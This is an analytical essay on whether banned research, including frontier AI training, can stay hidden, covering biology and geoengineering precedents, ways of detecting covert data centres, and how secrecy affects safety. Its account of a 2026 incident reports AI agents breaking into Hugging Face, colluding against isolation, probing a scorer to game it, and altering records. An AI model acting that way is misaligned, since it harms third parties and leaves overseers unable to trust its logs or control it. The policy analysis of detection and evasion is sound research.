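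He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, secretly started pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. Chinese guidelines from 2003 barred this but carried no clear penalty. Scientists elsewhere broadly agreed that it was too early to try, because a mistake could affect the child's whole body and pass to later generations. From 2017 his team recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV rely on to enter cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls in the autumn of 2018, and another had a third gene-edited child the following year.

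Chinese investigators and a court later established how the work had been concealed. The team forged the ethics approval, and the hospital named on the document denied having reviewed anything. Other men gave blood in place of the fathers, because Chinese rules excluded HIV-positive men from fertility treatment. Some of the doctors who handled the pregnancies did not know that the team had edited the embryos.

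The couples did not get a fair account either. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine development. It offered costly fertility treatment for free, but a couple who withdrew after the embryo was in the womb might have to repay the cost. The form also disclaimed responsibility for unintended changes to the child's DNA. The couples did not need gene editing to protect their children from infection, since clinics can already do that by washing the father's sperm.

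The science was poor as well. Some people are born with a version of CCR5 that lacks 32 letters of DNA, which makes them strongly resistant to HIV. Neither twin received that version. Their cells carry changes that no one had studied in humans, and one twin kept a working copy of the gene, so HIV can presumably still infect her. He's data also suggested that the edits differed from cell to cell, so testing a few cells of an embryo could miss a harmful change in others. He has said the children are healthy, but outside researchers have not been able to check.

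Several American scientists knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. In April 2018 he told one of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, about the pregnancy. Mello replied that he disapproved and did not want to be kept informed, but he did not raise the alarm publicly. Joy had wanted verification to rely partly on scientists blowing the whistle on their colleagues, which failed in this case.

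The journalist Antonio Regalado found the project's documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials and published the story in *MIT Technology Review* on 25 November 2018. The project was in the register only because He was about to announce his results, and he released videos about the twins the same day. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

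He wanted to be famous for being first, so he was always going to reveal the secret himself. The UCSF team also published its result, and the data eventually exposed what it had kept secret. Scientists who break rules for credit are a poor guide to whether people who break them for money or power will disclose what they did. A company with a banned AI model could earn money from the model's work without telling anyone where the work came from.

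The restriction explains why He hid the work, since no committee in China could have approved it. It is less clear whether children would have been safer without it. Reviewers of a legal trial would probably have caught several of these flaws, but legal trials might also have led to many more children being born with edited genes while the technique was unreliable. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said openly in 2019 that he wanted to do something similar. Russia's health ministry called it premature, and there is no sign that he went ahead.

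### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight into space, for example with fine particles in the stratosphere. People object to it because it might disturb rainfall or the ozone layer, and because politicians could use it as an excuse to stop cutting emissions. No US federal law forbids it. Universities and local authorities have imposed most of the restrictions, under pressure from the public and other scientists, so this case is the closest to the one the 2016 panel imagined.

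The best-known experiment was Harvard's SCoPEx. Frank Keutsch, David Keith and their colleagues planned to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they wanted to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected to the lack of consultation and to the purpose of the research. Harvard's advisory committee recommended a delay, and in March 2024 the university announced that the experiment was over. The dust would have been harmless, and the data would have helped scientists judge the risks of anything larger. Public objection stopped this safety research, as the panel had warned, but did not drive it underground.

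In April 2024 researchers led by the University of Washington began spraying fine sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how such particles might brighten clouds. They had given little notice, partly to avoid a backlash, and city officials said they learned of the test from the press. The city stopped the test. Its consultants then found no measurable health risk, but in June the council voted unanimously against letting the test resume. In 2025 journalists obtained records showing that the team had hoped to follow it with a test over thousands of square miles of ocean.

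Like the health researchers in Kempner's study, the Alameda team drew less attention to lawful research because it expected hostility. The tactic backfired. The council might well have been more receptive if the scientists had told it about the plan, though it might also have refused sooner.

Private companies have also moved into the field. Luke Iseman, who founded Make Sunsets in 2022, released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission. He then talked to reporters and sold "cooling credits". When the Mexican government said in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, the company moved its launches to Nevada. A few grams have no detectable effect. By comparison, Mount Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 put about 15 million tonnes of the gas into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by roughly half a degree. Make Sunsets advertises its launches,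 but the early ones carried no instruments to track the gas.

Stardust, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, is far more serious than Make Sunsets and has been far less open. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, is a former deputy chief scientist of Israel's atomic energy commission, and by late 2025 the company had raised about $75 million. It was developing its own particle and had not yet published the composition because it wanted to patent it first. Stardust says it would work only for governments and intends to publish its research. If its scientists are good, it may well be more careful than Make Sunsets, but outsiders could not check that while the particle was secret. Openness evidently doesn't guarantee care, so a government that demanded only disclosure would not necessarily get careful research.

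Both companies appeared after the Swedish flight was cancelled, which fits the idea that public objection pushed research from universities into private hands. But Stardust, like AI companies, has ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Open research also gained another sponsor in 2025, when a British government agency committed about £57 million to studying ways of cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments with public consultation.

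### Projects that leave no trace

All four cases are well documented, which makes them unrepresentative, because historians can't write about research that stays secret. The UCSF breach, Cline's treatments and the pregnancies from He's edited embryos entered the record because their concealment failed. They show some of the ways secret research is discovered, but they can't be used to estimate how much is never discovered.

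Research that people abandon is also easy to overlook. Mertz's 1971 experiment would be forgotten if it had not led to a famous conference. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, has tried to correct for this with its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

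AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet for decades scientists hardly studied it. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. Regulation made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build, and companies built too few to learn how to build them cheaply. Challenge trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until other trials had shown that several vaccines worked. AI Impacts did not find a hidden industry that carried on in any of these cases. Its best example of secret defiance is the Soviet weapons programme.

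These cases lend support to the view that restriction can work, but there are reasons for doubt. AI Impacts found its cases by looking for restraint, so they cannot show how common restraint is. Its biggest doubt is that it isn't clear who could have collected the benefits, so perhaps nobody was strongly tempted to pursue the work. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for what they make. The taboo on geoengineering also took hold while the field was small, whereas thousands of people have built careers in AI.

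An invented example shows how much the two gaps in the record could matter. Suppose that restrictions hit 100 projects, and 80 stop, 12 move elsewhere openly and 8 go into hiding, of which 4 are later exposed. A historian might find all 12 open projects, the 4 exposed ones and only 8 of the 80 that stopped. Sixteen of those 24 projects continued, so the historian would conclude that two-thirds of restricted research carries on, when the true share is a fifth. The historian would also believe that every hidden project is eventually exposed. The real numbers are unknown, but anyone who argues from famous cases risks overestimating how often restricted research continues and underestimating how often hidden research stays hidden.

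### The cases compared

Colleagues, defectors, pathologists who had kept samples, and journalists exposed the hidden episodes; government inspectors discovered none of them. This suggests that protecting people who speak out is at least as valuable as inspections, though inspections may work better for AI because a data centre is harder to conceal than a test tube.

| Case | Restriction and reason | Who carried on | How it came to light | What happened to safety |
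|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Voluntary pause, then NIH guidelines, for fear of dangerous new microbes | Most scientists, within the rules; the UCSF team and Cline broke them | Rumours and journalists, then a patent trial | No danger from the UCSF breach; Cline gave two patients an untested treatment |
| Soviet biological weapons | Treaty ban on a weapon of mass destruction | The state, behind a civilian organisation | Defectors, hidden autopsy samples and Yeltsin's admission | At least 66 deaths at Sverdlovsk, and officials lied about the cause |
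| Gene-edited babies | Chinese guidelines, because mistakes could harm children and their descendants | He Jiankui's small team | A journalist's search, just before He's own announcement | Three children with poorly understood changes to their DNA |
| Solar geoengineering | Decisions by a university and local authorities, for fear of side effects and weaker climate policy | Make Sunsets openly, Stardust mostly in private, British-funded researchers openly | Press reports and the companies' own statements | No known harm, but Harvard's risk research ended and outsiders could not fully check Stardust's |

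## Whether banned AI development could stay hidden

A ban on AI development would achieve little if nobody could tell who was breaking it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI's risks, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. Unlike uranium and centrifuges, he wrote, data and computing power are easy to obtain and have countless legal uses. He also thought the government lacked the people and equipment to check, so it would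 have to ask companies and universities to certify that they were obeying.

Much depends on whether the ban covers small experiments or only the training of frontier models.

### Small experiments

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much computing power it takes to invent a better training method. Barnett, a colleague of Aaron Scher's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations used in two capable open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded how fast the researchers' equipment was, because some ideas need many chips, but only briefly. Testing ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model across many chips, took almost no calculation, but the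 researchers used equipment about as fast as 50 H100s.

About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible under a separate limit of 10²¹ operations, roughly what it took to train GPT-2. The two halves are not quite the same, since ZeRO would fit within the limit on operations but require more than eight H100s. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, relies on this result and calls groups of eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

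Barnett's figures are rough. Researchers seldom publish failed experiments, so the totals understate how much computing power they used. But people with fewer chips would probably waste less, so the totals may overstate how much the work requires. Barnett looked only at open models and at pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and companies like OpenAI may work quite differently in private.

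He concluded that "compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress". This finding is more credible because his institute's campaign would have benefited if limits on chips alone could stop progress. However, it also supports the institute's view that governments should restrict some research as well as chips.

An idea that works in a small experiment may not work in a large model, and the reverse can also happen. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so it looked unimpressive. It became important only when models grew. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at the largest scale it considers to two changes that help large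 models much more than small ones. One was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

Limited computing power would constrain a small hidden group, but perhaps less than it seems. The inventors of the transformer ran their experiments on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. A hidden group could make a discovery of that importance, but it would have trouble telling the discovery apart from a dozen ideas that looked equally good in small tests, and it couldn't build a frontier model with any of them.

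### Training a frontier model

Eight H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish an experiment of 10²¹ operations in about 3.6 days.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, 500,000 times as many. The same eight H100s would need about 5,000 years. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, a developer would need about 145,000 H100s to finish in 100 days.

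*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 145,000 would draw about 190 megawatts, more than 150,000 American homes use. The chips alone use about 100 megawatts of that, at 700 watts each, and the other equipment in the servers uses the rest. The table also includes the price of the chips, based on a 2025 figure of roughly $500,000 for sixteen.

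| | A small experiment | Training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| H100s and time | 8 for 3.6 days | 145,000 for 100 days |
| Power | About 10 kilowatts | About 190 megawatts |
| Price of the chips | About $250,000 | About $4.5 billion |

A ban could also cover training runs of intermediate size, which are the hardest to deal with. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill starts at 10²⁵ operations, which a thousand H100s could perform in less than ten months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with a limit of 10²⁴. A thousand H100s would reach that in a month, and a hundred would take less than ten months. A stricter limit therefore covers runs that can be done with fewer chips and are harder to find.

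The draft treaty would require owners to register any group of more than sixteen H100 chips and keep it in a monitored building. Scher and his coauthors expect authorities to register groups of 10,000 or more on the first day, groups of a hundred by about the hundredth day, and the smallest groups by the second year. An owner who meant to break the rules would presumably not register, so authorities would need other ways to find the chips.

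### What authorities could observe

Authorities could track new AI chips from the factory fairly easily, because the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes nearly all of them and only three companies make the fast memory these chips need. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace all but around a million of the rest.

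A sales record may show who bought a chip without showing where it is. Epoch AI has located buildings that house only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for very large buildings and used public information. Governments could do better because they can demand manufacturers' records. They can also use customs data to follow important components across borders, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests.

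*Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, twice as many as the Grok 4 calculation requires. These chips would be of little use for frontier training if thousands of different people owned them, but a government might hold a large share in one place. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate that a secret project would have 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before accounting for the chance of discovery. That estimate assumes the world has far more chips than it does now.

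Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre would have to be to escape each method of detection. Satellites detect large ones mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and could fit into 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers normally used for much larger buildings. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100 equivalents looks like what a hospital or supermarket might have on its roof.

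The main test of this used a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies have better images and may well be able to find smaller sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it about their nuclear activities.

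Electricity companies know which customers use a lot of power around the clock, as data centres tend to, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do so too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is few enough for inspectors to visit them all. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt, and many ordinary businesses use that much power as well. Scher and his coauthors suggest that inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had converted it into a data centre. This would be practical for smelters, but much less so for offices.

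Scher thinks at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to push frontier AI forward. If some of the best left their jobs and stopped publishing in the same year, their colleagues would probably notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A large data centre also needs builders, electricians and cooling technicians, whom authorities could interview. Banks and tax authorities could look for the money. Spending $4.5 billion on chips would probably leave some financial record, but a $250,000 purchase is ordinary for a small company.

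### Whistleblowers

Colleagues and defectors exposed several of the hidden projects in biology, and they might do the same for AI. Scher ranks whistleblower channels first among the ways to find covert projects. He proposes secure, anonymous ways to report and rewards for doing so, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme as a model. That programme gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the money the government collects as a result, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter most to someone inside a foreign government's programme.

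AI laws have begun to protect some whistleblowers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Such laws mainly stop a company from punishing its staff, which helps someone at a legal company that is cutting corners. Someone who has worked on a banned project would also fear prison, so a government that wanted them to come forward would probably have to offer immunity too.

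Employees might not reveal banned AI development. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of employees, and they kept it secret for years. A company in a democracy would have far more trouble keeping its staff quiet, since many AI researchers already speak publicly about the dangers of their work and can call a journalist.

Combining several methods makes detection more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sales records, power data, satellite images and informants each have a 40% chance of exposing a secret data centre within a year. If these chances were independent, the project would have only a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of staying hidden for the year. They are not independent, because a government that can keep its staff quiet is probably also good at hiding its purchases, so the real chance of staying hidden would be higher. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that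 nobody could completely rule out a deliberately hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

### Scher's 28 mechanisms

A ban on research would require more than finding data centres. Scher lists 28 mechanisms, in four groups, that could help governments check whether others are obeying such a ban. Most have precedents in other fields.

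| Group | Examples | What already exists | What remains untested or unready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblower channels, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Financial rewards for whistleblowers; interviews by chemical weapons inspectors | Lie detection that works reliably; the right to inspect any site at short notice, which the Chemical Weapons Convention grants but no country has used |
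| Organisations known to be capable of banned research (12) | Resident auditors, automated review of computer code, advance review of research plans | Full-time government inspectors at American nuclear power plants, since 1978 | Automated review that a rival government would trust; tests of ability that an AI model cannot recognise as tests |
| Use of registered chips (5) | Checks on training methods and data, limits on which models a chip can run | AI companies' own filters for prohibited uses; cloud companies' tools for spotting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining | Proof to outsiders that the checks cover every chip |
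| Limiting the spread of dangerous models and knowledge (3) | Preventing the development of models that can do AI research, protecting model weights and algorithms | Secrecy rules for nuclear weapons designs; export controls on some hacking software | A way to establish the most that a model can do; company security that can resist a foreign government |

The precedents show that people have accepted similar intrusions elsewhere, but they don't show that the methods would work for AI. Scher thinks governments could introduce the simpler ones, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, fairly easily. Many of the checks on chips still need years of research or at least a serious engineering effort. *Introducing Plan A* expects the technology for monitoring data centres to take one or two years, though its author has recommended grants to organisations building it and may be optimistic.

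One proposed check, a review of the code for every big training run, could make up for the difficulty of finding small experiments. A hidden group that discovered a better training method on eight chips would need a large data centre to make full use of it, and inspectors could look for methods in the code that nobody had published or registered. The check would make a small group's discovery much less useful, but it would not work against a government with a large secret data centre.

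Under these measures, inspectors might read researchers' files, monitor their computers and review their papers before publication. Scher warns that a government could use the same powers for political repression. In the United States, compulsory review before publication could also be challenged as an unconstitutional prior restraint. A country might reasonably decide to tolerate some undetected small experiments rather than monitor all of its computer scientists.

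### How well Villasenor's claim holds up

Villasenor was largely right about small experiments. Eight chips are easy to buy and have many legal uses, and nobody has a reliable way to find them. Even Scher, who wants a ban on some AI research, reaches the same conclusion about experiments of this size.

Villasenor was mostly wrong about frontier training, even though the letter he was answering asked for a pause only on models more powerful than GPT-4. The 145,000 chips and 190-megawatt power supply are not "readily accessible". He also doubted that the government could easily list the organisations a moratorium would cover. It could not list everyone who uses AI, but Epoch AI has identified the owners of most of the world's AI chips from public information alone, and few of those owners could train a frontier model.

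His point about legal uses is harder to answer. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. A company with 200,000 registered chips could therefore break a ban without hiding any of them. Joy foresaw this difficulty of distinguishing legal from banned uses in 2000.

Inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing. Training a model and using it to answer questions produce different patterns of power use and of traffic between chips, which software might learn to recognise. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to check that the result matched. If they still weren't satisfied, Scher and his coauthors would have them switch the chips off and make sure the chips stayed off. This would work, but it would also stop the data centre's other work, so companies and governments would resist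 it.

Until better monitoring exists, a ban on frontier training would depend heavily on inspectors inside the companies and employees willing to talk. Villasenor's exception for whistleblowers weakens his argument considerably, because a large training run at a company involves hundreds of people, any of whom could report it.

### Why detection may get harder

All of this describes the chips and methods of the mid-2020s. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. These are better algorithms, new kinds of AI that need less computing power, and the creation, release and independent spread of dangerous models.

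More efficient algorithms could make a training run small enough for satellites to miss. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A training run like Grok 4's draws about 190 megawatts, and satellites start to miss data centres at about 10, so the power needed would have to fall by a factor of 19. That would take about 2.7 years at the slow rate and less than nine months at the fast one. The work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which would shorten the slow estimate to just under two years for anyone who could still get new chips.

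These times are probably too short for a world with a ban. The estimates describe an industry that spends enormous sums on research, and progress would slow if most of that research stopped. If the largest gains come mainly in large models, as the *Linkpost* argues, small hidden data centres would also benefit less than the average suggests. A hidden group would also have to learn of new methods or invent them itself. But even fairly slow improvement would eventually make a fixed limit on computing power useless, and a ban could not erase people's knowledge of existing algorithms.

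However, another trend could make hidden research easier to detect. In Barnett's 2025 study, the computation used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed hardly any. He projected that by 2028 a typical innovation would involve about a thousand H100s, which would be easier to notice than eight. Part of this growth happened because researchers had more chips, so it is hard to say how much of it was necessary.

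A government that expected a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and one that already had chips in military data centres might refuse to let foreign inspectors see them. Smuggled chips also lack proper records. Most AI chips are still in a small number of large data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. The number of chips authorities miss matters more than the share. If the world's stock doubled and authorities could still find 98.5% of it, they would miss twice as many chips as before.

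Developers are learning to train a single model across several distant sites. If the technique improves enough, they might not need one enormous data centre. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters of chips, but they would have to intrude on many more people.

Scher and Barnett both worry most about models that can do AI research without much human help. A secret project now needs skilled people as well as chips, and any of those people might reveal it. If a model could do most of their work, the project would have fewer employees and would not need to recruit well-known researchers, so interviews and whistleblower rewards would be less likely to expose it.

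Such a model would also be easier to hide than the project that created it. Barnett writes that a model which takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a single small group of chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. He therefore thinks a ban would have to come before anyone trained such a model, because authorities would otherwise have to watch every place that could run it.

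Barnett recommends steps governments could take now without a ban. They could build location tracking into new chips, protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. The United States and China could also tell each other where their largest data centres are. He considers the costs fairly small, but they might not be small for a university that had to rent from a large cloud company. More renting would also give those companies even more control over who can do AI research.

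He admits that nobody can identify the point at which detection becomes impossible, and concludes that governments should act early. This is a reasonable argument for cheap preparations, such as keeping track of chips. It is a weaker argument for an immediate ban, because someone could have made it at any time in the past decade and could make it in any future year. The case for urgency is strongest for AI systems that do research, since companies are openly trying to build them.

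## How secrecy affects safety

If some AI work did escape detection, secrecy would not necessarily make it more dangerous. The people running it would want to avoid a serious accident, which might expose them. But only their own staff could test the system, so nobody outside could point out problems they had missed.

### What a hidden project loses

Developers tend to test for failures they have already thought of. Outside testers bring other methods, and their jobs don't depend on the project going ahead. He Jiankui forged his ethics approval and so avoided reviewers who would probably have caught several flaws in his plan. A covert AI project would have the same problem, because each outside tester would be another person who knew the secret.

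Hidden projects also can't warn others when something goes wrong. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, other laboratories waited more than a decade for the details. AI developers train similar models in similar ways, so a fault in one model may well turn up in another. Projects that operate openly can share warnings. In a small example from March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used to run public AI models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it published an account so that others could see what such an attack looks like (METR, 2026).

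The staff of a hidden project could still read reports like METR's and other published safety research. Much of the harm from their secrecy would therefore fall on everyone else, who would learn nothing from the project's failures. If the staff found a good way to catch a model deceiving its operators, they could perhaps publish it anonymously, but other researchers would have little reason to trust a result they could not check.

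Secrecy also reduces criticism. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race is likely to promote secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks. A ban might also remove critics from inside a project, because the researchers who worried most about the danger, or about prison, would presumably leave first, and those who stayed would be less inclined to object. Nobody has measured this effect in AI, but it seems at least as important as the loss of outside testers.

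Companies that operate legally can also silence their staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms soon afterwards, but bad publicity would not free the staff of a covert project in the same way.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

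OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test of their hacking ability. The aftermath provides the best record so far of how an AI company discloses a serious failure. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the break-in on 21 July and added updates over the following weeks. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs events inside the company from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August. The table compares the two accounts.

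| Date | Inside OpenAI | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An AI agent tries to attack an internal system | Nothing |
| 4 July | Agents cause an outage; OpenAI revokes stolen credentials and fixes a software flaw | The software's maker learns of the flaw |
| 16 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, unaware that its own models are responsible | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
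| 20–21 July | OpenAI realises that its models did it | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 28 July | OpenAI's review continues | The agents also used accounts on four other services |
| 5 August | | The trouble began in May |
| 26 August | | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

The public learned about the May events 89 days after they began. For most of that time OpenAI did not know there had been a break-in, so it was not concealing one. Within a day of realising it was responsible, it said so publicly. The more serious failure was inside the company, which failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the incident as much a failure of alignment, meaning the models' goals, as of security.

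OpenAI knew about the outage of 4 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face started. An early public report would have given other AI developers a reason to check their own test environments. It might not have protected Hugging Face, since nobody could have guessed which company the agents would attack. OpenAI's announcement may well have prompted Anthropic to look for the breaches it disclosed at the end of July, though this is a guess based on the timing.

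The public account also changed as more people examined the evidence. In July, OpenAI said the models had been trying to steal the test answers. The outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. These explanations call for different precautions, because protecting the answers better would not stop an agent that was trying to deceive the scorer.

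OpenAI first called the stronger of the models "pre-release". A week later it described the model as an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) it named the model as the main driver of the incident. A safety law that applied only to released models would not have covered this one.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. But only OpenAI could shut down the model and read the records of what it had done. If a covert project had developed the model, Hugging Face could still have protected its own servers and reported the attack to the police, but the model might have gone on to attack someone else.

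Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded from the incident that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on openly shared models, so one would expect him to hold this view. The incident supports him on the value of sharing information, but it provides little evidence about whether developers should publish the models themselves.

### How much the outside investigators could see

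Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the terms on which they worked. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they pointed out gaps.

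The investigators learned things that nobody could have found out from Hugging Face's side. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also altered small parts of roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. A company's own logs are therefore not a fully reliable guide to what its models did, and a summary of those logs gives an inspector even less to rely on.

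OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first attacks in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's planned fixes either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. Their private version quoted the models' reasoning more than a hundred times, but OpenAI limited the public one to thirty direct quotations to protect its intellectual property. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Other safety researchers still cannot study the missing passages.

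METR also admits in a footnote that its investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The investigators stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The admission is to METR's credit, but it shows the weakness of voluntary access, which is that investigators who need a company's invitation have to consider whether they will be invited again.

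METR has since called for deeper independent investigations. According to The Decoder, the access METR wants includes running the models involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed some matters. A company that lets outsiders investigate can still control much of what they learn, though far less than if it let nobody in.

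### When secrecy protects people

Some information makes the world more dangerous when it spreads. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that safety research can also make AI more capable, so a country that shares it may strengthen a rival's most dangerous systems. Some safety research also requires sensitive facts. To estimate how much damage an AI model could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers may need to know exactly how to attack the grid.

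Even a small disclosure, such as whether a model is defended against attack, can make the model easier to fool. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) examines adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Attackers often prepare these inputs on a substitute model before trying them on the real target, and they can choose a better substitute if they know whether the target is defended against such inputs. The paper measures how much this knowledge helps attackers by comparing a game in which attacker and defender choose at the same time with one in which the attacker sees the defender's choice first.

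Giving outside evaluators access to secrets also creates a risk, because thieves can target the evaluators. The key stolen from METR gave access only to public models, but a key to an unreleased model would have been much more valuable to a thief.

These are good reasons to withhold particular details, but not to hide a whole project. After the July outage, OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw so that the maker could fix it before criminals learned how to exploit it. Developers could similarly describe a dangerous AI method to a regulator and to other laboratories with good security without publishing it. A covert project could not safely tell regulators or other laboratories about such a method.

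### The race model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Secrecy might also make competition less dangerous, because a team may take more care if it doesn't know that a rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how such knowledge affects the risk of disaster.

In a simple model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The most capable team usually wins whatever precautions it takes when μ is large, but a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions when μ is small.

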